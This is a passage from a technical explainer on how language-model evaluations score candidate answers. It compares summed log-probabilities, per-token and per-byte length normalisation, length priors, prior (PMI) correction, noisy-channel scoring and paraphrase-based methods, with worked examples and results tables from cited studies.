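The argument for correcting is that a class is distinct from the string that names it. Renaming the class from "Business and Finance" to "Business" raises its probability on text 1 from 0.0135 to 0.05 and so changes the prediction, although the news story, the model and the class are the same. For classification, this seems the better argument. The sum is the right score for predicting which words the model will write, but an evaluator sorting news stories wants to know which class fits, and that doesn't depend on the number of words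 in the class name. However, the argument doesn't establish how large the correction should be.

### Dividing by the length

The usual correction is the mean score, the summed score divided by the label's length. For a label of $m$ tokens that takes up $b$ bytes of storage, the two common versions are:

$$\text{per token: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) \qquad \text{per byte: } \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

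In the standard encoding an English letter or a space takes one byte, "é" takes two and a Chinese character usually three. Neither mean needs another run of the model. "Sports" has 6 bytes and "Business and Finance" has 20, so the two-text example comes out like this:

| Text | Candidate label | Summed score | Mean per token | Mean per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, interest rates | Sports | −3.91 | −3.91 | −0.65 |
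| 1, interest rates | Business and Finance | −4.31 | −1.44 | −0.22 |
| 2, football match | Sports | −2.30 | −2.30 | −0.38 |
| 2, football match | Business and Finance | −5.91 | −1.97 | −0.30 |

The mean per byte makes the same choices as the mean per token: right on text 1, wrong on text 2.

The separate token scores show the cause. On the football text, "Business" has a log-probability of −4.61, "and" has −1.20 and "Finance" has −0.11. "Business" scores low because the story isn't about business. The other two score much higher because they are easy to guess after "Business", and they raise the average to −1.97.

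Taking the mean also weakens the evidence in the first token. The probability of "Business" falls from 0.05 on text 1 to 0.01 on text 2, a drop of 1.61 in log probability. This lowers the long label's summed score by 1.61 but its per-token mean by only 0.54, because the label has three tokens. "Sports" is a single token, so any change in its log probability changes its score by the full amount. On text 2, "Sports" has a probability of 0.10, 37 times the long label's 0.0027, but its mean score is still lower. It would need a probability above 0.139, the cube root of 0.0027, to score higher.

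An evaluator could make a label win by padding it with predictable tokens. Adding a fourth token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.95 would raise the long label's mean on text 2 from −1.97 to −1.49, though the longer string is less probable and no more accurate.

SGLang, which uses the per-token mean by default, documents an extreme case of this. According to its developers, even strong models fail when the options are "Paris" and "Antidisestablishmentarianism". Suppose the long word has six tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of one in a million and each of the other five a probability of 1. The word's mean log-probability per token is then the same as that of a single token with a probability of 0.10. "Paris" loses whenever the model gives it a lower probability than that, which can easily happen if the model is more likely to begin its answer with "The capital".

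The per-token mean can over-correct even when the labels contain no long or rare words. In the film-review example from the previous section, "neutral" had a probability of 0.40 and "very positive" had 0.50 × 0.55. The per-token mean gives "very positive" a score of 0.52, the geometric mean of its two token probabilities, and "very negative" a score of 0.47. Both now rank above "neutral", even though the word they share, "very", expresses no opinion by itself.

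### The same probabilities, different predictions

A second defect of the per-token mean is that it depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models give every string the same probability, and for some text both give "Sports" 0.05 and "Computers" 0.04. "Sports" is one token for both models, but "Computers" is one token for model A and two, "Compu" and "ters", for model B. The summed log-probabilities are −3.00 for "Sports" and −3.22 for "Computers" in both models, so both choose "Sports". With the per-token mean, model A still chooses "Sports", but model B's score for "Computers" becomes −1.61, so model B chooses "Computers".

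The per-token mean still selects "Sports" for model A. For model B, it divides the −3.22 by two, which gives −1.61, and selects "Computers". The two models assign the same probability to every text but would get different accuracies on the same benchmark. A researcher who compared them would mistake the gap for a difference in ability.

The per-byte mean avoids this, because the number of bytes in a string doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits it. Both models get −3.00 / 6 = −0.50 for "Sports" and −3.22 / 9 = −0.36 for "Computers", so they again give the same prediction, but it is now "Computers", the less probable label. A per-byte mean makes comparisons between models fair, but as the football text showed, it can over-correct just as the per-token mean does.

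### Results on real tasks

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense saw the over-correction on the Yahoo questions. Dividing by length spread the predictions better over short and long labels, but the model now over-predicted labels with easily guessed endings, in particular "Business & Finance". They also scored the eight datasets from the previous section both ways. These are the changes in macro-F1, in points, when the per-token mean replaces the summed score:

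| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| SST-5 | −3.7 | −7.3 |
| Yahoo | −0.7 | +3.3 |
| DBpedia | −3.4 | −5.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | +2.3 | −6.6 |
| TREC-50 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
| Banking77 | −1.5 | −1.6 |
| CLINC150 | +8.2 | +8.8 |
| Average | +0.5 | −1.0 |

On average, the correction has almost no effect. Many of the changes are smaller than the spread between runs with different solved examples, which was often several points. The gain on CLINC150 is too large and too similar in both models to be chance. Results on SST-5, the film reviews, got worse in both models, which fits the arithmetic for "very positive" above. Length normalization did much better when combined with a correction for labels a model favors before it reads the input. A later section describes this combined method, normalized contextual calibration.

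The effects are larger on multiple-choice benchmarks, where the candidates are whole phrases or sentences. Gu and colleagues scored 15 base models on ten of these benchmarks in the answer-text format. They compared the plain sum, the mean per token, the mean per character, and a score that subtracts the log-probability of the answer without the question. No rule was best on every benchmark. The mean per character gave the highest accuracy for all 15 models on HellaSwag and for 13 on ARC-Easy, which covers school science. On OpenBookQA, also about science, the score with the subtraction was best for all 15. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense, each of the two means was best for seven models.

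Gu and colleagues therefore fixed one rule per benchmark and recommend that everyone use it. This makes results comparable, and the recommended rule was usually within about a point of the best one for each model. But they chose the rules based on accuracy, and higher accuracy doesn't prove that a rule is fairer. If the right answers in a benchmark are the longer ones, a rule that favors long answers will score well for that reason alone. HellaSwag may have this problem, as discussed in the section on benchmarks that models can answer without the question.

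### Treating length as a prior

In *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (ICML 2026), Oostermeijer found that over-correction is common on multiple-choice benchmarks. Summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens tends to penalize long answers, but dividing the sum by length often favors them. Oostermeijer analyzes when each rule is appropriate and shows that the size and direction of its bias depend on how answer lengths are distributed. An evaluator therefore can't choose one rule for a model and assume it suits every benchmark.

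Oostermeijer proposes a third rule, Bayesian accuracy. It sets an explicit prior, an assumption about how probable each answer length is, and combines it with the model's scores to compute each candidate's posterior probability. It then picks the candidate with the highest posterior. This removes linear length effects, which add or subtract the same amount for every unit of length.

A deliberately simple rule of the same kind shows the mechanism. Let $m_k$ be the length of candidate $y_k$ in tokens and let $\pi(m)$ be the prior weight of length $m$. The posterior is

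$$\frac{\pi(m_k)\,P(y_k \mid x)}{\sum_j \pi(m_j)\,P(y_j \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so only the numerator affects the ranking. Its log is the summed score plus $\log \pi(m_k)$. If all lengths have the same weight, the second term is a constant and the ranking is that of the plain sum. If the weight grows by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$ with every token, the score becomes

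$$\log P(y_k \mid x) + \lambda\, m_k$$

which is a fixed bonus of $\lambda$ per token. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores on text 1 are −2.91 for "Sports" and −1.31 for "Business and Finance". On text 2 they are −1.30 and −2.91. Both predictions are right, and they stay right for any bonus between 0.20 and 1.80.

Dividing the long label's score by three raises it more when the score is more negative. The increase is 2.87 on text 1 and 3.94 on text 2, where the label fits worse. A fixed bonus raises the score by the same amount on both texts, so it preserves the full difference between the model's scores for them.

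The evaluator still has to choose $\lambda$. Picking the value with the highest accuracy would tune the rule to the test. The evaluator could instead measure how much summed scores fall, on average, per additional token across all the options in a benchmark, right and wrong, and add that amount back. This uses only scores the model has already computed. But the average is wrong for many labels. "Finance" after "Business and" lowers the score very little and an unexpected name lowers it a lot, yet both get the same bonus.

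Bayesian accuracy also needs no extra runs of the model, and it consistently showed less length bias than the sum or the mean across benchmarks and numbers of solved examples. This doesn't show that its predictions are better, since a rule that picked answers at random would have no length bias either. Still, Bayesian accuracy is the only one of the three rules whose assumption about length is explicit, so critics can object to it.

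### When the prompt lists the options

Everything so far concerns the answer-text format. When the prompt lists the options, length can have the opposite effect. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025), a stress test of text-only models, lengthens either the right option or a wrong one without changing its meaning, for instance by adding to "Paris" that the city is famous for its art and food. The extra words could only lower the summed score of "Paris" in the answer-text format, but in a list they may make the option look more like a proper answer.

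Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas measured this preference in models that answer questions about images (*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, 2026). The models choose which of four descriptions fits a photo of, say, a bird or a car. The researchers had GPT-4o write four versions of each question: all options long, all short, only the right one short, and only the right one long. There were 5,976 questions in all.

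On bird photos, with the species names left out of the options, these were the accuracies in percent:

| Model | All long | All short | Only the right one short | Only the right one long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 62.8 | 45.2 | 92.8 |
| o4-mini | 71.7 | 66.0 | 44.3 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 80.0 |

Atabuzzaman and colleagues use the version with four long options as the baseline, and every model is less accurate than that when the right option is short. Part of the loss occurs because a short description contains fewer details to check against the photo, and accuracy also falls when all four options are short. This could account for the whole drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got 54.5% whether all the options were short or only the right one. GPT-4o and o4-mini lost another 18 and 22 points when only the right option was short, clearly because the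 long wrong options attracted them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model, went from 64.9% with all options long to 26.6% with only the right one short. When the researchers blurred the photos, its accuracy gap between the two versions with unequal option lengths grew from 67 to 72 points, so length seems to matter more when the image provides less information.

They then tried to remove the bias from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers. One method divides an option's score by its length raised to a power $\alpha$, where 1 is full normalization and 0.1 a mild version. Another subtracts the score the option gets without the image. A third uses the fact that a model computes its answer in a series of layers, and that the preference for long options appears only about halfway through. It reads a provisional answer from the early layers and prefers it where the final answer differs in a way that length could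 explain. On the same bird questions the accuracies were:

| Correction | Only the right one short | Only the right one long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 93.4 | 60.0 |
| Length, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 30.5 | 92.2 | 61.4 |
| Length, $\alpha = 1$ | 41.9 | 85.8 | 63.9 |
| Subtracting the score without the image | 46.5 | 74.5 | 60.5 |
| Early layers | 45.5 | 24.7 | 35.1 |
| Early layers, told which kind of question it is | 48.4 | 95.0 | 71.7 |

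Every correction helped when the right option was short, and every one except the last hurt when it was long. The last did well on both because the researchers gave it information that nobody has in a real test, namely whether the right answer is shorter or longer than the wrong ones. Without that information, a rule that favors short options penalizes a long answer whether it scores highest because of its length or because it is right. The averages also give both kinds of question equal weight, so full length normalization would lower the score on an exam whose right answers are mostly long.

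The published formula for the length correction divides a log-probability, which is negative, so a larger $\alpha$ should favor longer options. In the results it favored shorter ones. Dividing a positive number, such as the probability itself, would have that effect, so the calculation probably didn't follow the formula. The other methods show the same trade-off, so it doesn't depend on this discrepancy, but the figures for $\alpha$ are poor evidence about the ordinary mean score.

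### What evaluation software reports

The lm-evaluation-harness reports accuracy from summed scores as `acc` and accuracy from length-normalized scores as `acc_norm`. EleutherAI doesn't use the mean per token because it wants results that don't depend on the tokenizer. Its older explanation and its task guide define `acc_norm` using the mean per byte, but according to the harness's *Metrics* page, the current code divides by the number of characters and has a separate `acc_bytes` for bytes. The two are identical for plain English. If all options are in Chinese, dividing by bytes instead of characters changes every score by about the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. The rankings can differ if one option is in Latin letters and another is not.

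Hugging Face's *Metric List*, in the documentation for its Lighteval library, recommends normalizing by length. Lighteval's developers later added the mean log-likelihood per token. Their note on the change, *Probability Metric + New Normalization*, reports that it worked better than `acc_norm` for most languages other than English. So this tokenizer-dependent rule, which EleutherAI rejects on principle, may work better in practice where characters are a poor measure of length.

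Since no default is safe, the simplest precaution is to report accuracy under both the summed log-likelihood and the mean per token. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) does this on ARC-Easy because the answers differ in length. A large gap between the two accuracies suggests that length is deciding many of the predictions. If they are close, the choice of rule makes little difference to accuracy, but length may still matter, since both rules can get the same question wrong.

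If all labels have the same length, correcting for length doesn't change their ranking, because it divides every score by the same number. The letters A to D are the usual example. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models know the numerical precision they run at, instead gives all its candidate answers, such as "16-bit", the same format and number of tokens, and ranks them by summed score.

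A length correction is guaranteed to leave the prediction unchanged only if the labels have equal length in the unit it divides by. "Yes" and "no" are normally one token each, so the summed score and the mean per token pick the same label, but "yes" has three characters and "no" has two. If a model gives "no" a probability of 0.50 and "yes" 0.40, the summed score picks "no". The mean per character is −0.35 for "no" and −0.31 for "yes", so `acc_norm` picks "yes". On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gu and colleagues use no length correction.

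## Several wordings of the same answer

A label of any length can score badly when the model also gives probability to other wordings of the same answer. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, so any probability the model gives to "Economics" or "Markets" for the interest-rate story leaves less for "Business and Finance".

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem, in which different wordings of one answer split the probability but only one of them is a candidate. Its main example comes from CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options include "whirlpool bath", "puddle" and "coffee cup". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible one, but a model completing the text is much more likely to write "bathtub", which is not an option. The probability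 of "bathtub" isn't counted, so "puddle" can score higher than "whirlpool bath".

In another of their examples, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" when asked for the most populous nation in North America. If the evaluator writes "USA" as "U.S. of A.", the model ranks "Canada" higher, although its information about the two countries is the same.

Wordings that differ only in capital letters or spaces also compete, but they are fairly easy to deal with. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) keeps its prompt format consistent, starts each answer with a space to match the tokenizer, and checks the results with several answer formats, though these steps don't address synonyms.

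### Dividing by the label prior

Holtzman and colleagues propose to compare each label's probability after the input with the probability it has anyway, the label prior. The prior-corrected score is the summed score minus the log of the prior:

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}$$

This is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the input and the label. It measures by what factor the input makes the label more probable. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase everywhere, so a low probability after the question says little against it. With invented numbers:

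| Answer | Probability after the question | Label prior | Ratio | Prior-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bathtub (not an option) | 0.30 | 0.0003 | 1,000 | 6.91 |
| whirlpool bath | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 1,000 | 6.91 |
| puddle | 0.004 | 0.00004 | 100 | 4.61 |

The summed score picks "puddle" and the prior-corrected score picks "whirlpool bath". The correction works here because "whirlpool bath" is 150 times less probable than "bathtub" both with and without the question. In general, let $c$ be the meaning that several wordings express, and suppose that the wording $y$ always gets the same fraction $s$ of that meaning's probability. Then $s$ cancels:

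$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \frac{s \, P(c \mid x)}{s \, P(c)} = \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c)}$$

The fraction can change with the question. A question that mentions a hotel spa would make "whirlpool bath" more probable relative to "bathtub", and the cancellation would be incomplete.

The formula also doesn't specify how to compute $P(y)$, since a model always predicts a string in some context. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates without context varied widely, partly because many answers are extremely rare in web text. They therefore compute the prior as the probability of the answer after a short string that fits the task, usually the end of the prompt, such as "? the answer is:" for CommonsenseQA or "because" for questions about causes. This prior measures how common the answer is within the task. Contextual calibration, which the next section describes, also estimates the model's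 preferences from an input without content.

The choice of string may matter. The GPT-3 researchers had already tried a similar correction, with "Answer:" or "A:" as the context. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, it improved accuracy on only 5 of 17 datasets.

By Bayes' rule, the same ratio can be written the other way round:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

The input $x$ is the same for every candidate, so $P(x)$ doesn't affect the ranking. Ranking labels by the prior-corrected score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of the question given the answer. Every candidate is then scored by the probability of the same string, so the candidates' wordings no longer compete for probability.

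The two sides are equal for any single, consistent probability distribution over texts, but a language model's estimates needn't be consistent. To compute $P(x \mid y)$, the evaluator has to put the answer before the question. This makes a different and often stranger text, and the model's probabilities for it may not be consistent with those for the usual order.

The prior correction is also related to the length corrections in the previous section. If every token of a label had the same prior probability $e^{-\lambda}$, the label's log prior would be $-\lambda$ times its number of tokens, and subtracting it would add the fixed bonus of $\lambda$ per token. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is partly why dividing by length works. Tokenizers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so a label's token count is a crude estimate of how rare it is.

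### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues compared the rules on 16 test sets, using every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and no solved examples in the prompt. With the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), the prior-corrected score was best or tied for best on 10 of the 16. The table shows some of that model's accuracies, in percent. The last column is the accuracy from picking the option with the highest prior, without the question.

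| Test set | Summed score | Mean per token | Prior-corrected | Prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 | 10.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 | 16.3 |
| COPA | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 | 56.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 22.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 | 36.2 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 | 43.5 |

The gain on OpenBookQA is nearly 25 points, but competition may not account for all of it. Guessing gets 25%, and the option with the highest prior is right only 10.6% of the time. The wrong options are mostly the more common phrases, so any rule that penalises common phrases will do well, whether or not synonyms take probability from the right answer. On HellaSwag, the prior alone gets 43.5%, also against 25% for guessing, so subtracting it removes useful evidence. COPA doesn't fit this pattern, because its prior does slightly better than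 chance but the correction still helps.

Holtzman and colleagues give a similar explanation for the failures. HellaSwag's wrong endings are machine-written and often odd even when read alone, so an ending's probability without the passage helps identify the right one. In ARC-Easy, many right answers are stock phrases from science lessons, and the plain sum gives those high scores.

Across 15 different prompts for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the prior-corrected score had the higher average at every model size. At 175 billion parameters, though, the advantage was 2.3 points (74.8% against 72.5%), while results varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the prompt mattered more than the scoring rule.

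The drop in ARC-Easy accuracy seen with GPT-2 and GPT-3 also occurred in a newer model. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter English model from scratch. It got 71.6% with the summed score and 61.2% with a prior correction.

### Reversing cause and effect

Holtzman and colleagues tested whether competition explains the gains by removing it completely, which is possible with COPA, a set of 2-option questions about causes and effects. One item begins "The bar closed because", and the options are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gives the first option a higher probability, although bars usually close because of the hour.

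In the flipped version, the options come first and the model scores the same ending after each, as in "It was crowded so the bar closed" and "It was 3 AM so the bar closed". GPT-3 now picks the correct option. The flipped version is also less sensitive to wording. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowers the log-probability of the answer from about −16 to about −20 in the original order, while the log-probability of the ending stays at about −12 in the flipped order.

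On the flipped questions, the summed score, the mean and the prior-corrected score always give the same answer, because the scored string is the same for both options, so its length and prior are too. With the largest GPT-3, all three reached 83.6% accuracy. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason the sum and the mean do worse on the original questions.

The accuracies support this only weakly. If competition lowers the summed score's accuracy, removing competition should raise it. Accuracy rose for four of the eight model sizes, by at most 4 points, stayed the same for one, and fell for three, including the largest, where it went from 85.2% to 83.6%. Flipping also makes the sentences less natural, which is how Holtzman and colleagues explain why the prior-corrected score did better on the original questions (89.2%) than on the flipped ones. The loss from less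 natural wording may have hidden a gain from removing competition, but the experiment can't separate the two. In the example of the bar, though, one wording of the correct answer is far less probable than another, and flipping removes the difference.

### Scoring the input given the label

Few questions can be flipped by swapping "because" for "so", but classification tasks are easier to flip because the evaluator can put the label in front of any text. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) does this for 11 datasets. To classify the review "A three-hour cinema master class", the usual method compares the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" after the review. The paper's method compares the probability of the review after "It was great" with its probability after "It was terrible".

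The name "noisy channel" comes from information theory and machine translation, where researchers have long picked the output $y$ that maximises $P(x \mid y)P(y)$. Min and colleagues treat all classes as equally probable in advance, so only $P(x \mid y)$ remains. The scored string is the same for every label, so the label's length doesn't enter the score. Trinh and Le's partial scoring of pronoun puzzles worked the same way.

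The experiments used GPT-2 Large with 16 labeled examples in the prompt. Each dataset had 20 runs, one for each combination of four sets of label wordings and five random draws of examples. The table gives the average accuracy and, after the slash, the accuracy of the worst run.

| Dataset | Label given the input | The same, prior-corrected | Input given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, 2 classes) | 58.9 / 50.6 | 66.8 / 51.7 | 85.0 / 83.1 |
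| AG News (news topics, 4 classes) | 34.0 / 25.0 | 51.2 / 34.4 | 68.5 / 60.6 |
| TREC (question types, 6 classes) | 27.2 / 9.4 | 31.6 / 13.0 | 42.0 / 26.8 |
| DBpedia (kinds of entity, 14 classes) | 32.5 / 7.1 | 71.1 / 55.2 | 58.5 / 40.0 |

On SST-2, the worst run of the usual method did no better than chance, while the worst run of the noisy channel method got 83.1%. The noisy channel method's results may vary less because the label's wording affects it less. But the runs also used different solved examples, so part of the difference may come from the examples affecting it less.

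By Bayes' rule, the last two columns should be the same, but they differ by 18 points on SST-2 and by 13 in the other direction on DBpedia. The equivalence doesn't hold reliably for real models, so an evaluator can't assume that results for one method carry over to the other.

Scoring the input also takes more compute. In the usual order, the model processes the text once and then a few tokens for each label. With the label in front, it has to process the whole text once for every label, so a dataset with 77 classes needs 77 passes over each text.

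For ordinary questions, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Reversal Blessing*, trained models that read from right to left. Such a model starts from the answer and predicts the question backwards, so it can compute $P(x \mid y)$ for any question without rewording it. They trained left-to-right models on the same data for comparison and scored those with the usual length-normalised method. The right-to-left models won on 4 of 11 benchmarks. These are some of the accuracies for models with 8 billion parameters:

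| Benchmark | Left to right, answer given question | Right to left, question given answer |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 39.2 | 45.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 45.0 | 48.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 25.0 | 31.7 |
| ARC | 68.3 | 56.2 |
| HellaSwag | 71.6 | 49.2 |
| PIQA | 77.8 | 59.1 |

The results are similar to those for GPT-3, with gains on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA and a large drop on HellaSwag. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gains to the removal of competition, but note that this can't explain why the method does worse on other tasks. The right-to-left models had a training loss 2% to 2.5% higher, which seems too small a difference to account for a drop of 22 points.

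A simpler explanation is that $P(x \mid y)$ leaves out how plausible an answer is by itself. PIQA asks for the sensible way to do an everyday task, so an option that describes something absurd is wrong whatever the question. Adding the answer's prior back in improved the right-to-left models' results on PIQA and on Social IQA, a test about social situations, but made them worse on the other benchmarks.

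### How much competition is possible

All these experiments measured accuracy, which can rise for reasons unrelated to competition. Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted to measure competition itself, which they define as the total probability of all wordings of the labels' meanings minus the total probability of the labels. Computing this directly would take a complete list of wordings, which nobody has, but it can't be larger than one minus the total probability of the labels.

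This gives a test for single predictions. Let $y_1$ be the label with the highest probability and $y_2$ the runner-up. Competition cannot have changed the prediction if

$$1 - \text{mass on the labels} < P(y_1 \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x)$$

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Together they have a probability mass of 0.90, leaving 0.10 for other strings. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be 0.45, still below 0.55, so the prediction stands. If "whirlpool bath" had 0.45 and "puddle" 0.30, with 0.25 elsewhere, the same assumption would give "puddle" 0.55, and competition between wordings could have decided the result.

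The interest-rate story fails the test by a wide margin, because "Sports" led by 0.0065 and 0.9665 of the probability lay outside the label set. That doesn't prove that competition between wordings caused the error, since the missing probability may have gone to text that names no topic.

Wiegreffe and colleagues applied the test to six models and three benchmarks. Few predictions passed in the answer-text format, which omits the options. On MMLU with eight solved examples, 4.6% passed for the base model GPT-3 davinci and 10.6% for text-davinci-003, a later instruction-tuned model. In the hybrid format, which lists the options, 66.8% and 96.9% passed. Listing the options leads the model to use the evaluator's wordings.

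Accuracy did not follow. These are the results in percent on MMLU, again with eight solved examples:

| Model | Options in the prompt | Mass on the labels | Accuracy, summed score | Accuracy, prior-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B (base) | hidden | 5.9 | 35.3 | 36.8 |
| | listed | 76.7 | 30.7 | 28.3 |
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | hidden | 8.0 | 41.0 | 44.6 |
| | listed | 87.0 | 40.3 | 32.5 |
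| FLAN-T5 XXL (instruction-tuned) | hidden | 4.8 | 34.9 | 40.4 |
| | listed | 94.5 | 53.7 | 40.0 |
| text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) | hidden | 12.4 | 52.1 | 57.2 |
| | listed | 97.8 | 67.8 | 55.0 |

Listing the options in the prompt greatly raised the total probability on them for every model, but only the instruction-tuned models became more accurate. On CommonsenseQA, OPT 30B's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 35.4%. If competition between wordings had been the main problem for the base models, listing the options should have helped them. But a list also changes the task, so this evidence isn't conclusive. A base model has to relate the question to the list and copy from it, which can be harder than continuing a sentence.

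In a separate comparison on MMLU without solved examples, Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the models the options, the question, or both. Seeing the options raised the average probability mass on the labels from 0% to 67%. Seeing the question added 3 points to the mass and 12 points to accuracy. The mass mostly shows whether the model has picked up the list of permitted answers, and is weak evidence of whether it can tell which one is right.

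The prior correction hurt all four models in the table when the options were listed and helped all four when they were hidden. The gains on OpenBookQA were again large, with text-davinci-003 rising from 46.0% to 68.0%. For base models, Wiegreffe and colleagues advise hiding the options and using the correction. For instruction-tuned models, they advise using the letter format (covered in a later section) without the correction.

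One likely reason for the losses is that Wiegreffe and colleagues computed the prior without the list of options. When the options are listed, a model can copy a rare phrase as easily as a common one, so rarity no longer lowers a phrase's score. Dividing by a tiny prior then gives rare phrases an unwarranted advantage. But they also tried a prior computed with the options listed, which should have fixed this, and it did worse than the one without them.

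### Answers that fit many questions

Wiegreffe and colleagues also object to the correction on principle. Ranking by $P(x \mid y)$ removes the competition between wordings of an answer but introduces competition between questions. The probabilities of all possible questions given an answer add up to one, so an answer that suits many questions gets a low score on each.

Prior correction can favor a much less probable answer even when no synonyms are involved. Suppose the question is what most people drink when they are thirsty, and the options are "water" and "coconut milk". In this invented example, the model gives "water" a probability of 0.40 after the question and a prior of 0.01, which is relatively high because "water" answers many questions. "Coconut milk" has a probability of 0.01 after the question and a prior of 0.0001. The ratios are 40 for "water" and 100 for "coconut milk", so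 the prior-corrected score picks "coconut milk", although it is 40 times less probable after the question.

This happens because the correction removes the fraction $s$ that a wording gets, the part that competition affects, but also divides by $P(c)$, the prior of the meaning itself. A ranking free of competition would use $P(c \mid x)$ alone. The two rankings are sure to agree only if all the candidate meanings are equally probable in advance.

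The correction in effect assumes that an option's general probability is unrelated to whether it is right. Zhang and colleagues think this is fair for multiple-choice tests, since test writers generally make every option a reasonable piece of text. It seems less fair for a test like HellaSwag, whose wrong options are odd in themselves.

### Adding up the wordings

A more direct remedy is to estimate $P(c \mid x)$ by adding up the probabilities of several wordings. *kNN-Prompt* (Shi, Michael and colleagues, 2022) does this with "fuzzy verbalizers". For each label word, the method automatically collects the five words with the most similar vectors in a standard set of word vectors, plus the label word's synonyms in ConceptNet, a database of word meanings. The label's score is the total probability of all these words.

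Their full system also looks up similar passages in a large collection of text, but they tested the parts separately. Averaged over nine classification tasks, GPT-2 Large got 56.2% with the plain label words, 63.4% with synonyms, 65.0% with the prior correction and 67.1% with both. Synonyms alone add 7.2 points and the prior correction alone adds 8.8, but together they add only 10.9, less than the sum of 16. The two methods therefore seem to fix some of the same errors, which is reasonable evidence that the prior correction reduces competition, among other effects.

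It is hard to decide which words belong on the list. Shi and colleagues' list for "terrible" includes "plain" and "upset", but a film can be plain without being terrible. Their list for "technology" contains "science", and the one for "sports" contains "play". A longer list covers more wordings but also takes in words that fit other classes. A class with many synonyms also gets more probability than a class with few, whatever the text is about.

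For multiple-choice questions, the options are often whole phrases that no thesaurus covers. Janeiro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write up to five paraphrases of every option, right and wrong. Their method, ParaEval, scores an option by the highest total log-probability among its wordings. They take the maximum instead of adding the wordings' probabilities because they want to know whether the model can identify the answer in any form. With six wordings, the maximum is at most 1.79 (the natural log of six) below the log of the summed probabilities.

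To check whether this removes the effect of wording, they needed models with the same knowledge but different habits of phrasing. They trained an English model and a Spanish model on the same 120 billion tokens of text, machine-translated for the Spanish one, with tokenizers that compress the two languages about equally well. They also trained a second English model on text translated into Spanish and back. If the training texts have the same content, a gap between the models' scores should come mostly from wording.

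At 1 billion parameters, the English model led the Spanish one on ARC-Easy by 2.3 points with the original options and by 0.3 with the best paraphrases. On MMLU, the lead shrank from 2.7 points to 0.5. On HellaSwag, the English model led the one trained on back-translated English text by 4.4 points with the original options but trailed it by 1.3 with the best paraphrases. Averaging the log-probabilities of the paraphrases did not close the gaps, since one clumsy paraphrase can lower an option's average.

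ParaEval makes these models' results more alike, but it does not reliably make them better. These are accuracies of the English models in percent, with the sum over paraphrases in the last column:

| Benchmark | Model size | Original wording | Best paraphrase | Sum over paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1B | 72.3 | 70.5 | 71.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3B | 46.9 | 48.3 | 48.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 54.4 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
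| HellaSwag | 1B | 44.4 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| HellaSwag | 8B | 54.6 | 51.6 | 51.5 |

Summing over paraphrases is the closest anyone has come to the competition-free ranking, and it changes accuracy by at most about 3 points in either direction. This suggests that competition doesn't make label scoring seriously underestimate models. Wrong options have synonyms too, so competition lowers their scores as well.

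Two questions from ARC-Easy show how adding paraphrases can correct an answer or make it wrong. In one, about identifying minerals, the right option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", had a summed score of −28.9. Its paraphrase "Streak test" scored −10.6, the highest of any option. In the other, the right answer, "the direction of the motion", scored −7.2. The wrong option "the amount of distance traveled during motion" scored −20.8, but its paraphrase "distance traveled" scored −4.4, higher than the right answer. For the English 1B model, adding paraphrases changed 102 answers from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong.

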